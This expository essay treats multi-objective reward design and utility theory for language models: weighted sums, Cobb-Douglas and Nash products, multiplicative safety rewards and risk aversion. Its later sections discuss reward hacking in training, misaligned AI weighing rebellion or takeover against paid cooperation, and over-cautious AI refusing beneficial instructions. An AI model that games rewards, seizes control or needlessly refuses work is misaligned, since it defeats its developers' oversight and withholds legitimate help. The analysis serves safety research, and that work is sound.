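An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no available alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an efficient outcome. As *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains, the converse needs a convexity condition. Roughly, every mixture of two achievable outcomes must itself be achievable, or at least no better than something achievable. Without that condition, some efficient outcomes may not maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights.

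Suppose a language model can give three answers. One scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, another scores 1 and 9, and a compromise scores 4.5 on both. The compromise is efficient, because each of the others is worse on one objective. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety. The helpful answer then totals 1 + 8w, the safe answer 9 − 8w, and the compromise 4.5. The compromise beats the helpful answer only if w is below 0.4375 and beats the safe answer only if w is above 0.5625, so no weight ranks it first.

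On a graph, maximising a weighted sum means pushing a straight line outwards until it last touches the set of achievable outcomes. The line can touch a bulge in the boundary but can't reach into a dent. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls efficient points in a dent "unsupported". If the whole boundary bends inwards, weighted sums find only the extremes, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out. The boundary has this shape when output is the cube of the hours spent, since 10 hours can produce 1,000 units of one objective or, if split evenly, only 125 of each.

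A curved indifference line can touch the boundary inside a dent if it bends more sharply than the boundary does. If we add the square roots of the scores, the compromise answer gets 4.24 and the two extreme answers get 4. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) favour a different method, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best attainable score by a weight and minimises the largest result. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4.5 for the compromise and 8 for either extreme, so this method also picks the compromise. To use it, the designer has to know or estimate the best attainable score on every objective.

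Randomising also fills the dent. A model that chooses between the two extreme answers by coin toss averages 5 on both objectives, which beats the compromise. Qiu and colleagues prove that if an agent may randomise freely, the set of average scores it can achieve has no dents, and weighted sums can find every efficient policy. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the agent never needs to mix more non-random policies than it has objectives.

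Whether this solves the problem depends on what the designer cares about. Each user still gets an extreme answer, and half of the users get an answer that scores 1 for safety. The coin toss wins with 4.47 if the designer averages the scores before taking square roots, but it scores 4 and loses to the compromise if the designer takes the square roots for each answer and then averages.

Even where weighted sums can find every efficient policy, they give the designer poor control over which one the agent chooses. In the original 10-hour example, the boundary is a straight line from 10 units of the first objective to 9 of the second. One ratio of weights makes every point on the line equally good, and any other ratio makes the agent choose an endpoint. Qiu and colleagues note the same difficulty on any flat part of the boundary. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025)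 compared several multi-objective learning algorithms in simple environments and found that scalarisation functions, not only linear ones, often struggle to approximate the efficient set.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the poor results of fixed weights in language model training to dents in the boundary, in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. The theorem about randomised policies doesn't rule this out, even though language models choose their answers partly at random. It applies to agents that can adopt any randomised policy, and a network of fixed size may not be able to learn all of them.

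Lu and colleagues also give a simpler reason to change the weights during training. Some objectives reach their ceiling early, and training with fixed weights continues to put effort into them. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. One of their methods keeps the designer's weights in the same proportion but increases the whole reward when the model reaches a new efficient combination of scores. They compared this method with fixed weights across three training algorithms and three sets of weights. Its average results were better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons and mixed in the other five.

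Their other method changes the weights themselves, moving effort towards the objectives whose improvement contributes most to overall performance. In the comparison they highlight, it outperformed all three sets of fixed weights. Like the equal-marginal rule, it directs effort to where it achieves most. However, the rule also requires a judgement of how much each improvement is worth, and Lu and colleagues intend their method for cases where the designer has not supplied that judgement.

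## Complementary goods and the Cobb-Douglas form

A left shoe is nearly worthless without a right one. Economists call such goods perfect complements because they are useful only together in a fixed proportion. Osborne and Rubinstein represent a preference for matching shoes with the utility function min(x, y), the smaller of the two quantities. Someone with three right shoes and one left shoe has a utility of 1, and a fourth right shoe doesn't change that. Economists call this Leontief utility, after Wassily Leontief, who assumed that industries combine their inputs in fixed proportions. According to Oregon State University's *Preference and Indifference Curves*, the indifference curves for most goods lie between the right angles of perfect complements and the straight lines of perfect substitutes.

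Pihlakas also uses left and right shoes to illustrate AI objectives that are worth little without each other. As of November 2025, his benchmarks had not implemented perfect complements. Fluency and accuracy in translation are close to perfect complements, because a translation is of little use if it is fluent but inaccurate, or accurate but unreadable.

### One formula from substitutes to complements

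A single formula covers both extremes and the range between them. For a response with helpfulness h and safety s, where a is the weight on helpfulness, it is:

U = (a × h^ρ + (1 − a) × s^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) credits the formula to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow and colleagues. The parameter ρ (rho) can take any value up to 1 except 0, where the formula is undefined but has a limit. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a person changes the proportions of two goods when their relative price changes by 1%. Here it equals 1/(1 − ρ) whatever the quantities, so economists call these functions the constant-elasticity family.

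When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted average, so the two objectives are perfect substitutes. When ρ is close to 0, h^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln h, and the formula approaches:

U = h^a × s^(1−a)

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas used in 1928 to relate manufacturing output to labour and capital. With equal weights it is the geometric mean, √(hs). As ρ falls further, the lower score increasingly determines the result. At ρ = −10, for example, a score of 9 contributes less than a billionth as much to the sum as a score of 1. As ρ approaches −∞, utility approaches the minimum of the two scores, whatever the weights.

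Suppose a language model can give either of two responses. Response A scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while response B scores 4 for each. The table applies the formula with equal weights, and its fifth column gives the marginal rate of substitution at A.

| ρ | Form | A | B | Helpfulness per unit of safety at A | Helpfulness needed to match B if safety is 1 | Score if helpfulness is 9 and safety is 0 |
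|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | | 4 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 4 | 81 | Impossible | 0 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 4 | Unlimited | Impossible | 0 |

The average ranks A first, and the geometric mean and the minimum rank B first. The order changes at ρ = 0.5, where the formula ranks responses by the sum of the square roots of their scores.

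When ρ is above 0, enough helpfulness can make up for any lack of safety. At 0.5, a response with zero safety matches B if its helpfulness reaches 16. When ρ is 0, helpfulness can make up for low safety but not for zero safety. If safety halves, helpfulness must double to keep the total the same, whatever the starting scores. When ρ is below 0, low safety caps the total. Under the harmonic mean, a response with a safety score of 1 always scores less than 2, however helpful it is. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *GTAlign* that a zero on one objective makes the total zero only if ρ is 0 or less.

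The parameter also determines how an agent divides its effort. The agent with 10 hours and a tenfold difference in yields spent at least nine hours on the more productive objective when it added the outputs or their square roots. Under the geometric mean, it spends five hours on each objective, whatever the yields. Under the minimum, it spends only 0.91 hours on the more productive objective and 9.09 on the other, because it needs equal output from both. An agent with a negative ρ devotes most of its time to whichever objective is harder to improve. This helps a neglected objective catch up, but the agent can end up spending nearly all its time on an objective that barely responds to effort.

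The choice of ρ can also decide which of two trained models looks better. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with an equally weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which get 2 out of 3 points when the rewards are added but would get zero if they were multiplied.

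The researchers raised the weights on lagging rewards during training. In tests of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, their method gave scores of 60.7 for accuracy, 70.2 for format and 69.3 for length, averaged over three sets of problems. Fixed weights gave 37.5, 94.4 and 94.2. The model trained with fixed weights has a higher average of the three scores (75.4 against 66.8) and a higher geometric mean (69.3 against 66.6), but a lower harmonic mean (62.7 against 66.5) and a lower minimum (37.5 against 60.7). Anyone who wants correct answers will choose the model trained with adjusted weights, so equal weights in the utility function with ρ at 0 or above misdescribe what they want. They could lower ρ or put more weight on accuracy.

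### Units and zero points

Safety and helpfulness scores rarely have natural units. A designer might score safety out of 10 or 100, and might start the scale at 0 or 1. The next table shows what happens to responses A and B if the designer multiplies every safety score by 10, or instead adds 10 to every original safety score.

| Safety scores | Average, A and B | Geometric mean, A and B | Minimum, A and B |
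|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1 and 4) | 5 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| Multiplied by 10 (10 and 40) | 9.5 and 22 | 9.49 and 12.65 | 9 and 4 |
| Increased by 10 (11 and 14) | 10 and 9 | 9.95 and 7.48 | 9 and 4 |

Multiplying the safety scores by 10 reverses the order of the two responses under the average and the minimum, but not under the geometric mean, because both responses' geometric means are multiplied by √10. Safety now counts ten times as heavily in the average, which the designer could correct by dividing its weight by 10. The minimum compares safety directly with helpfulness, so both must be on a common scale.

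Adding 10 to the safety scores does not change the order under the average, but it reverses the order under the geometric mean, which depends on ratios. B's safety score is originally four times A's, which outweighs A's helpfulness score being 2.25 times B's. After the addition, B's safety score is only 1.27 times A's. Adding only 1.4 points produces a tie, and adding any more puts A ahead. Even moving a rating scale from 0–4 to 1–5 removes the veto, because no response can then score zero.

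The Cobb-Douglas form therefore works with arbitrary units but requires a meaningful zero. It also doesn't work for negative scores. Scores of 9 and −1 have no real geometric mean, and scores of −9 and −1 have the same product as response A's scores.

The Cobb-Douglas form is hard to apply to a reward model because it needs positive inputs with a meaningful zero. A reward model's scores have no natural zero and can be negative, because people's comparisons determine only the gaps between them. Exponentiating the scores makes them positive, but the form then ranks responses exactly as a plain average of the original scores does. For two scores h and s, the geometric mean of e^h and e^s is e^((h+s)/2), which rises and falls with the average of h and s.

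A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), also makes scores positive, by turning any number z into one between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a product of sigmoids is a sum of log-sigmoid rewards, a form that some developers apply to reward models. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used sigmoids to train language models that modify candidate drug molecules. A property that needs improving scores 0.5 when it reaches its target, and the curve is steeper for properties that need only a small change. A property that is already good enough scores highly inside a permitted band and falls towards zero on either side, like a homeostatic objective with a target range. The reward is the geometric mean of these scores.

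Gao and colleagues counted a molecule as a success if it improved the target properties and kept the others stable. Before reinforcement learning, their model, based on the open model Mistral, succeeded in 33.7% of cases. Training with an arithmetic mean lowered that to 24.2%, while a geometric mean raised it to 39.7%, and adding the sigmoids raised it to 48.9%. A version that compared candidates separately on each property and combined the results with a smoothed minimum reached 47.0%. Measuring success separately from the reward formula made the test of the geometric mean fairer, but success required meeting several conditions at once, so the task favoured rewards that treat properties as complements.

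### Sums of logarithms and the Nash product

Taking the logarithm of the Cobb-Douglas form turns it into a weighted sum:

ln U = a × ln h + (1 − a) × ln s

Taking the logarithm of a Cobb-Douglas function doesn't change how it ranks responses, so a designer who adds up logarithmic utilities is using Cobb-Douglas preferences. With equal weights, response A scores 1.10 and response B scores 1.39. Multiplying all safety scores by 10 adds 1.15 to both, so their order doesn't change. But if helpfulness has a weight above 0.63, A ranks first despite its low safety.

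The same product appears in bargaining theory, where the quantities are different people's utilities. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed conditions that a reasonable bargain between two people should meet. He proved that only one rule meets them all, which is to choose the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the two people's utilities and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get if they failed to agree. Only outcomes that leave both people at least as well off as without an agreement are eligible, so two losses can't multiply into an apparent gain.

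Subtracting each person's no-agreement utility from their utility gives the Cobb-Douglas form the meaningful zero it needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero and the unit of each person's utility arbitrary, but neither affects which outcome maximises the product of these differences. Unlike adding utilities, maximising this product therefore doesn't require anyone to decide how many units of one person's utility equal a unit of another's.

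Suppose the scores of A and B are the utilities of two people instead of helpfulness and safety. If both would get 0 without an agreement, the products are 9 for A and 16 for B, so they choose B. If the first person would get 3 without an agreement, the products are 6 and 4, so they choose A, which gives the first person 9 and the second only 1. The Nash product therefore favours people with good alternatives. Developers who use it to balance the interests of an AI system's users have to decide what each user would get without an agreement, and that decision can determine the result.

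*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes one application to AI, by Zhong and colleagues in 2024. They learned a separate reward for each party from recorded comparisons, then optimised a single policy for all the parties under Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. In their standard forms, these objectives are the product, sum and minimum of the parties' utilities, corresponding to ρ = 0, 1 and −∞.

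Zhu and colleagues train a language model on √(UL), the geometric mean of a "user welfare" score U and an "LLM welfare" score L. Both scores are weighted averages of measurable features. Answer quality makes up half of U, and the rest rewards suitable response length and short reasoning. Answer quality also makes up 40% of L, and the rest depends on length, format and the quality of a payoff table that the model writes before answering. The two scores therefore overlap a good deal, and L mostly measures what a developer wants from the model.

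They compared this reward with an equally weighted sum of U and L, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model trained on √(UL) scored higher on √(UL) in all four tasks (0.500 against 0.426 in maths), as expected, since that was its training objective. It also had the higher average of the reported U and L scores in all four tasks (0.514 against 0.459 in maths), even though the other model was trained on their sum. The advantage may come from how well training works with each formula, and it doesn't show that √(UL) better describes what users and developers want.

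The system also uses two different rules for combining payoffs. Zhu and colleagues write that the model picks the action with the highest geometric mean in its payoff table. Their training prompt instead has the model maximise the sum of payoffs that can range from about −5 to 5. A geometric mean could not rank actions with negative payoffs.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Designers who add rewards together have to give safety enough weight that other objectives can't outweigh it. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward that adds scores for safety, helpfulness and efficiency and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments with similar weights on safety and the refusal penalty, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The researchers then made the safety weight much larger. This can work when the other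 scores have upper limits, but the weight has to be large enough that safety still counts for more when those scores reach their limits.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a multiplicative reward that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Each response to a safety-related prompt is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for compliance with the safety policy (s), and the reward is h × s. A severe violation therefore earns zero, however helpful the response is. Under this rule, response A would earn 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and response B would earn 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

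A score of zero for either safety or helpfulness makes the product zero. A safe refusal that helps nobody therefore earns the same reward as a dangerous answer, and the product alone gives a model no reason to prefer the refusal. The OpenAI team deals with this by counting indirect help. A refusal that includes an explanation and suggests safe alternatives can score well for helpfulness, so the model can earn a high reward without complying.

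The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying the two scores still permits trade-offs when the safety score is above zero. A fully helpful response with a minor violation that lowers its safety score to 0.8 earns 0.8, while a fully compliant response with a helpfulness score of 0.7 earns only 0.7. To rule out such trade-offs, a designer would have to give every violation a safety score of zero or set a minimum safety score.

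The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison with training on refusals, it made responses to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) safer, kept safety similar on benign and malicious prompts, and made the model more helpful. The two methods used different example answers for training as well as different rewards, and neither reward added helpfulness and safety together. The results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show whether multiplying helpfulness and safety works better than adding them.

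*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) enforces format by multiplying a judge's score for safety and helpfulness by a format score, which is 1 if the response is coherent and has the required structure, and 0 otherwise. This works only if the judge's score is never negative. If the judge gave −1 for a dangerous answer, a format score of 0 would cancel the penalty, and the model would score higher by garbling its dangerous answers.

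Even a working veto applies only to individual responses, while training maximises the average reward. A model that earns 1 on 99 responses and 0 on one dangerous response averages 0.99, which is higher than the average of a model that never breaks the policy but earns 0.98 every time. If the designer averaged the logarithms of the rewards instead, the single zero would make the first model's average minus infinity.

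## Concave utility as an attitude to risk

The utility curve of an agent that maximises expected utility determines both how much each further unit is worth and which gambles the agent takes. This is why a logarithm penalises one dangerous response among a hundred so heavily.

Suppose an agent with no money can toss a coin for $100 or nothing. If its utility function is U = √x, the toss has an expected utility of 5, the same as the utility of $25. The agent would therefore swap the toss for any sure payment above $25, even though the toss pays $50 on average. Economists call the $25 the certainty equivalent of the toss, and they call the $25 difference between the average payoff and the certainty equivalent the risk premium. The agent is cautious because its marginal utility falls: the first $50 adds 7.07 to utility, and the second $50 adds only 2.93. As Naudé notes, concave utility makes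 an agent risk-averse, linear utility makes it risk-neutral, and convex utility, under which marginal utility rises, makes it risk-seeking. For example, an agent with U = x² would value the same toss at $70.71.

Naudé traces expected utility back to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to resolve a paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average payment, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. The game is worth $4 to a gambler with logarithmic utility and no other money. But if the payments are e², e⁴, e⁸ dollars and so on, expected logarithmic utility is infinite too. Only a utility function with an upper limit, such as the bounded exponential, keeps expected utility finite in every version of the game.

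### The Arrow-Pratt measures

The second derivative of utility, u″, shows how sharply the curve bends, but it depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, working separately in the 1960s, removed the unit by dividing by marginal utility:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

R(x) = x × A(x)

A is absolute risk aversion, which describes caution about gambles of a fixed size in dollars. R is relative risk aversion, the caution about staking a given share of wealth that γ sets in the power family. For a small gamble that averages zero and has variance σ², giving up a sure premium π lowers utility by about π × u′(x), while taking the gamble lowers expected utility by about −½σ² × u″(x). Setting the two equal gives:

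π ≈ ½ × σ² × A(x)

Under square-root utility, A is 1/(2x). An agent with $100 should therefore pay up to about 25 cents to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $10. The exact figure is 25.06 cents.

The table shows what a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth to an agent that already has $100 or $10,000.

| Utility | A(x) | R(x) | Worth of toss with $100 | Worth of toss with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
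| x | 0 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| √x | 1/(2x) | 0.5 | $45.71 | $49.94 |
| ln x | 1/x | 1 | $41.42 | $49.88 |
| 1 − e^(−x/100) | 0.01 | x/100 | $37.99 | $37.99 |
| −(x − 10,200)² | 1/(10,200 − x) | x/(10,200 − x) | $49.88 | $41.89 |

Agents with square-root or logarithmic utility become bolder about a given gamble as they get richer. An agent with a squared penalty becomes more cautious as it nears its target. Under the bounded exponential, wealth makes no difference, so economists call this shape constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. It is usually written 1 − e^(−αx), where α is the absolute risk aversion, here 0.01 per dollar. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)], which comes to about $38 for the coin toss. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same coin toss to explain its target for language models.

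### Objectives that fail together

Two functions with the same indifference curves can rank gambles differently, as in the bread and milk example. They can also differ on whether it matters if two objectives fail together. For example, xy and its logarithm, ln x + ln y, have the same indifference curves. Suppose one coin toss gives an agent (1, 1) or (3, 3), and another gives it (1, 3) or (3, 1). Under xy, the average utility is 5 for the first toss and 3 for the second, so the agent prefers the first. Under ln x + ln y, the average is 1.10 for both, so the agent is indifferent.

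The indifference arises because the expected value of u(x) + v(y) is the average of u plus the average of v, and neither average depends on whether the two objectives do badly at the same time. An additive utility function therefore adds no extra penalty when all objectives fail together, however concave its parts are. Suppose an agent can wire a hospital's lighting and ventilation through one switch, so that both fail on one day in 100, or through two independent switches that each fail one day in 100. With two switches, both systems fail on only one day in 10,000, but on about two days in 100 one of them fails. An additive function gives the two designs the same expected utility, although most hospitals would pay for the second switch.

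A designer can change which toss the agent prefers without changing its indifference curves. Under −1/(xy), the toss between (1, 1) and (3, 3) averages −0.56 and the toss between (1, 3) and (3, 1) averages −0.33, so the agent prefers the second. Economists call this attitude correlation aversion. Concavity alone doesn't produce it. The function √(xy) is concave, but under it the first toss averages 2 and the second 1.73, so the agent prefers the first.

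With a smooth utility function, if more of one objective raises the marginal utility of the other, as with xy and √(xy), the agent prefers the two to succeed or fail together. This suits complements, such as fluency and accuracy in a translation. If more of one objective lowers the marginal utility of the other, the agent prefers their failures to occur separately, which suits a main system and its backup.

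### A secure share or a gamble for everything

The safety argument for concave utility concerns an AI system that could try to seize far more than people would give it. Suppose it can accept a guaranteed 1% of all resources or gamble on a 10% chance of getting everything. In the table, s is the share it ends up with, and the last column gives the chance of success above which it would gamble.

| Utility of share s | Sure 1% | 10% chance of everything | Gambles if chance exceeds |
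|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |
| √s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| ln(1 + 1000s) | 2.40 | 0.69 | 34.7% |
| 1 − e^(−1000s) | 0.99995 | 0.10 | 99.995% |

The linear agent gambles, the square-root agent is indifferent, and the other two take the sure share. The scale of the curve matters as much as its general shape. An agent with utility ln(1 + s), which is also concave, gambles because the sure share is worth 0.010 to it and the gamble 0.069.

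In the forum essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024), Mako Yass argues that concave agents are easier to make plans with because they prefer stable conditions and are more willing to share. His extreme example of a convex agent is one whose utility doubles with every unit it gains. If it had 10 units, it would stake them all on a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of having 20. Almost no threat of ruin would deter such an agent if it had a slim chance of gaining more.

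Yass thinks trade with convex agents is possible. He imagines two friends who will both receive 10 gold coins or both receive 40, with equal probability. If one has utility √x and the other x², they can agree that the convex friend will give the other 10 coins if they each receive 10, and will get 10 coins from the other if they each receive 40. The concave friend's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.97, and the convex friend's from 850 to 1,250.

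Yass leaves open whether AI training will produce agents with concave or convex utility. Agents tend to do the most valuable things first, so each further unit of resources adds less value, which favours concavity. But developers may design rewards that rise steeply for small, late improvements, to keep a system from settling for easy gains, and this could favour convexity.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

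In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) apply this comparison to misaligned AI systems, meaning systems with goals their developers didn't intend. They suggest paying such systems to cooperate and letting them spend the money largely as they like. If a system's utility is linear in resources and it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe will keep it from trying. Developers couldn't afford that, and the system would have little reason to believe the offer.

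They therefore recommend training AI systems towards CARA, with α = 0.01 per dollar as a running example. Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing, a successful one has a 50% chance and brings almost unlimited wealth, and the system thinks there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promised payment of x dollars. Utility has a ceiling of 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. The system cooperates if:

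0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds when x is above 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Thornley and MacAskill round the offer up to $394, which they convert to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. More generally, if p is the chance of payment and q is the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed (1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)). If p is 90% and q is 50%, $82 is enough. If q is at least as high as p and the prize is large enough, no offer is enough.

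The proposal therefore doesn't cover systems that are almost sure to win. Thornley and MacAskill hope to buy safety research from weaker systems before those stronger ones exist. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on the same period, because a powerful AI might demand a substantial fraction of control over the future and would want even more to cover the risk of a broken promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that treating AIs as property leaves those with a drive for power no option but to seize it. He argues that a right to own things and make contracts would give them something to negotiate for.

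CARA is practical because a system that has grown rich remains as reluctant to gamble as before, and because trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing how much wealth the system thinks it has. Thornley and MacAskill also expect a reflective system to keep these preferences, since a CARA agent that refuses each gamble in a long independent series also refuses the whole series. Some other risk-averse agents would accept the series despite refusing each gamble on its own, and so might reason their way towards risk neutrality.

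Training for this has had partial success. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when stakes were low, then tested it on astronomically large prizes. Before these changes, the model chose the safe "Cooperate" option 2% of the time. That rose to about 70% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 39% when the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal activity. They say this is too inconsistent for a reliable failsafe. The questions were also hypothetical, so a model could answer them cautiously and still act differently when it had something to gain.

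Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if a description were always in their prompt. They then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The two Qwen models trained on the best of the twelve descriptions chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for those trained on the original format. On the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, an unintended side effect.

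### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if a person's concave utility of wealth makes them mildly cautious about small bets, it must make them absurdly cautious about large ones. For example, if they would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

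Dividing wealth into steps of $110 shows why. Refusing the bet means that gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 takes away, so each dollar of the gain is worth on average at most 10/11 as much as each dollar of the loss. Each $110 step is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the step below it. However many steps lie above the person's present wealth, together they are worth at most 11 times the first. Going down, each step is worth at least 1.1 times the one above, so the nine steps in a $990 loss are together worth at least 14.9 times that first step up, which is more than any possible gain is worth.

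Economists usually read the theorem as evidence that the curvature of people's utility of wealth doesn't explain their everyday caution, and many explain it by loss aversion instead. For a designer, the theorem means that a curve chosen for its effect on small bets will have drastic effects on large ones. In one of the test questions that Dhoot and colleagues reproduce, the model has $70,000 and chooses between two options. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and the second a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and each otherwise loses the whole $70,000. The second is worth about $679,000 on average and the first about $14,000, but the correct answer in the key is the first. With α at 0.01, losing $70,000 is so bad for the agent that it picks the option with the smaller chance of that loss.

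Thornley and MacAskill accept that such choices look unwise, but point out that the same aversion to risk makes a takeover unattractive. They add that α could be much smaller. If α is one millionth per dollar, an agent is indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it is close to neutral about ordinary sums. Buying its cooperation then takes about $3.9 million, which they think developers could afford for a very capable system. But the theorem still applies at a larger scale, and this agent refuses any gamble with an even chance of losing $700,000, however much it might win.

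### Excessive caution in useful work

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI this cautious could still be useful for investment or research. Its caution concerns its own resources, and employers can pay it to take risks with theirs, much as hedge funds pay cautious traders. Suppose profits on a project can range from zero to just under $10 million. If a developer pays an AI with α = 0.01 a bonus of −100 × ln(1 − profit/$10 million), the AI's utility is proportional to the profit. A profit of $5 million earns it $69 and a profit of $9 million earns it $230. Given a choice between a sure profit of $4 million and an even chance of $9 million or nothing, it takes the gamble, as a risk-neutral investor would.

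But training can make an AI too risk-averse. An AI with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, while one with α = 0.01 would cooperate. Dhoot and colleagues tested their models on gambles close to the point of indifference, and the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question.

Rich AIs might also stop working, since another dollar adds so little to their utility. Thornley and MacAskill answer that utility differences describe only choices between gambles and imply nothing about effort. This is true if effort doesn't lower the AI's utility. With α at 0.01, going from $10 to $11 adds 0.009 to utility, while going from $1,000 to $1,001 adds less than a millionth. If a task also subtracts 0.001 for effort, the AI will do it for a dollar when it has $10 but not when it has $1,000. Effort penalties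 are the usual remedy for an agent that keeps rechecking its paperclips, so a designer who wants both an effort penalty and concave utility has to reconcile them.

Payment doesn't fully solve the problem when the AI also cares about the outcome of its work. An AI with CARA preferences about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if following it added a tiny risk of disaster. Thornley and MacAskill advise developers not to combine CARA with a goal of maximising welfare, and to aim instead for AIs that follow instructions within rules.

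### When taking control is the cautious option

The argument so far assumes that cooperation is safe. A commenter on Yass's essay suspects that some concave agents would see killing all humans as more reliable than leaving them alive, because living humans are unpredictable. An agent that fears disaster under human control may regard taking over as insurance.

Thornley and MacAskill test this with an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, where it costs a dollar to make a blue one or prevent a red one. They add a 20% risk of a catastrophe that produces 2,000 red paperclips and that only a successful takeover prevents. Rebelling succeeds half the time, so it cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but this includes a 10.2% chance that the catastrophe happens when the AI has received its $394 and has 394 blue paperclips to offset some of the red ones. With α at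 0.01, the catastrophe is then only about 1/51 as bad. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to a 9.998% risk of the full catastrophe, slightly less than the 10% risk from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

The margin is narrow because the AI trusts the offer only slightly more than its own chances. If it were 90% sure of payment, cooperating would be equivalent to a risk of about 2.4%. But this result depends on the payment being useful in a catastrophe. If the AI could spend the money in only half of the catastrophes, its risk of a catastrophe without a payment it could use would be 14.9% at the original level of trust and 11% if it were 90% sure of payment. It would rebel in both cases. Thornley and MacAskill expect payments to keep their value because the AI can spend them on its goals immediately. That is less plausible for an AI whose worst outcome is losing everything it has built.

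Unpredictability is less of a problem. Suppose a takeover would bring 1,000 paperclips, and every other outcome is subject to the same random variation in the number of paperclips. That variation, however large, raises the payment needed for cooperation from 392.95 paperclips' worth to at most 393.18. The increase is small because the variation also affects failed rebellions, which makes rebelling less attractive as well as cooperating.

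### Competition from agents without limits

Even if risk-averse AIs behave well, they may lose out to agents that take more risks. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet at even money on a coin that it wins 60% of the time. With logarithmic utility, it stakes 20% of its wealth each time, and $1,000 typically grows to about $24 million after 500 bets. A CARA agent with α at 0.01 stakes about $20 however rich it is, and gains about $2,000 on average over the same number of bets. Thornley and MacAskill count this as an advantage, because misaligned AIs that avoid risky investments would struggle to gain power by accumulating wealth. It is a disadvantage if an AI is meant to keep up with less cautious rivals.

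Commenters on Yass's essay reply that reckless agents destroy themselves. A linear agent stakes everything on each bet, and of 1,000 such agents betting independently, only about six survive ten rounds. But each survivor has 1,024 times its starting wealth, so the group's expected total wealth is more than four times that of 1,000 logarithmic agents. After twenty rounds, the chance that any linear agent is left is below 4%. The reply therefore holds only if the gambling continues. Another commenter points out that it may stop, since an agent that has won everything has nobody left to bet against.

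Rivals might also try to hire a risk-averse AI away from its developer. The AI's caution helps the developer, because the AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. If it thinks its developer's promise of $394 has a 51% chance of being kept and a stranger's promise has at most a 50% chance, it stays with the developer even if the stranger offers the whole universe. The same caution works against a developer known for breaking promises.

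## Prospect theory: reference points and loss aversion

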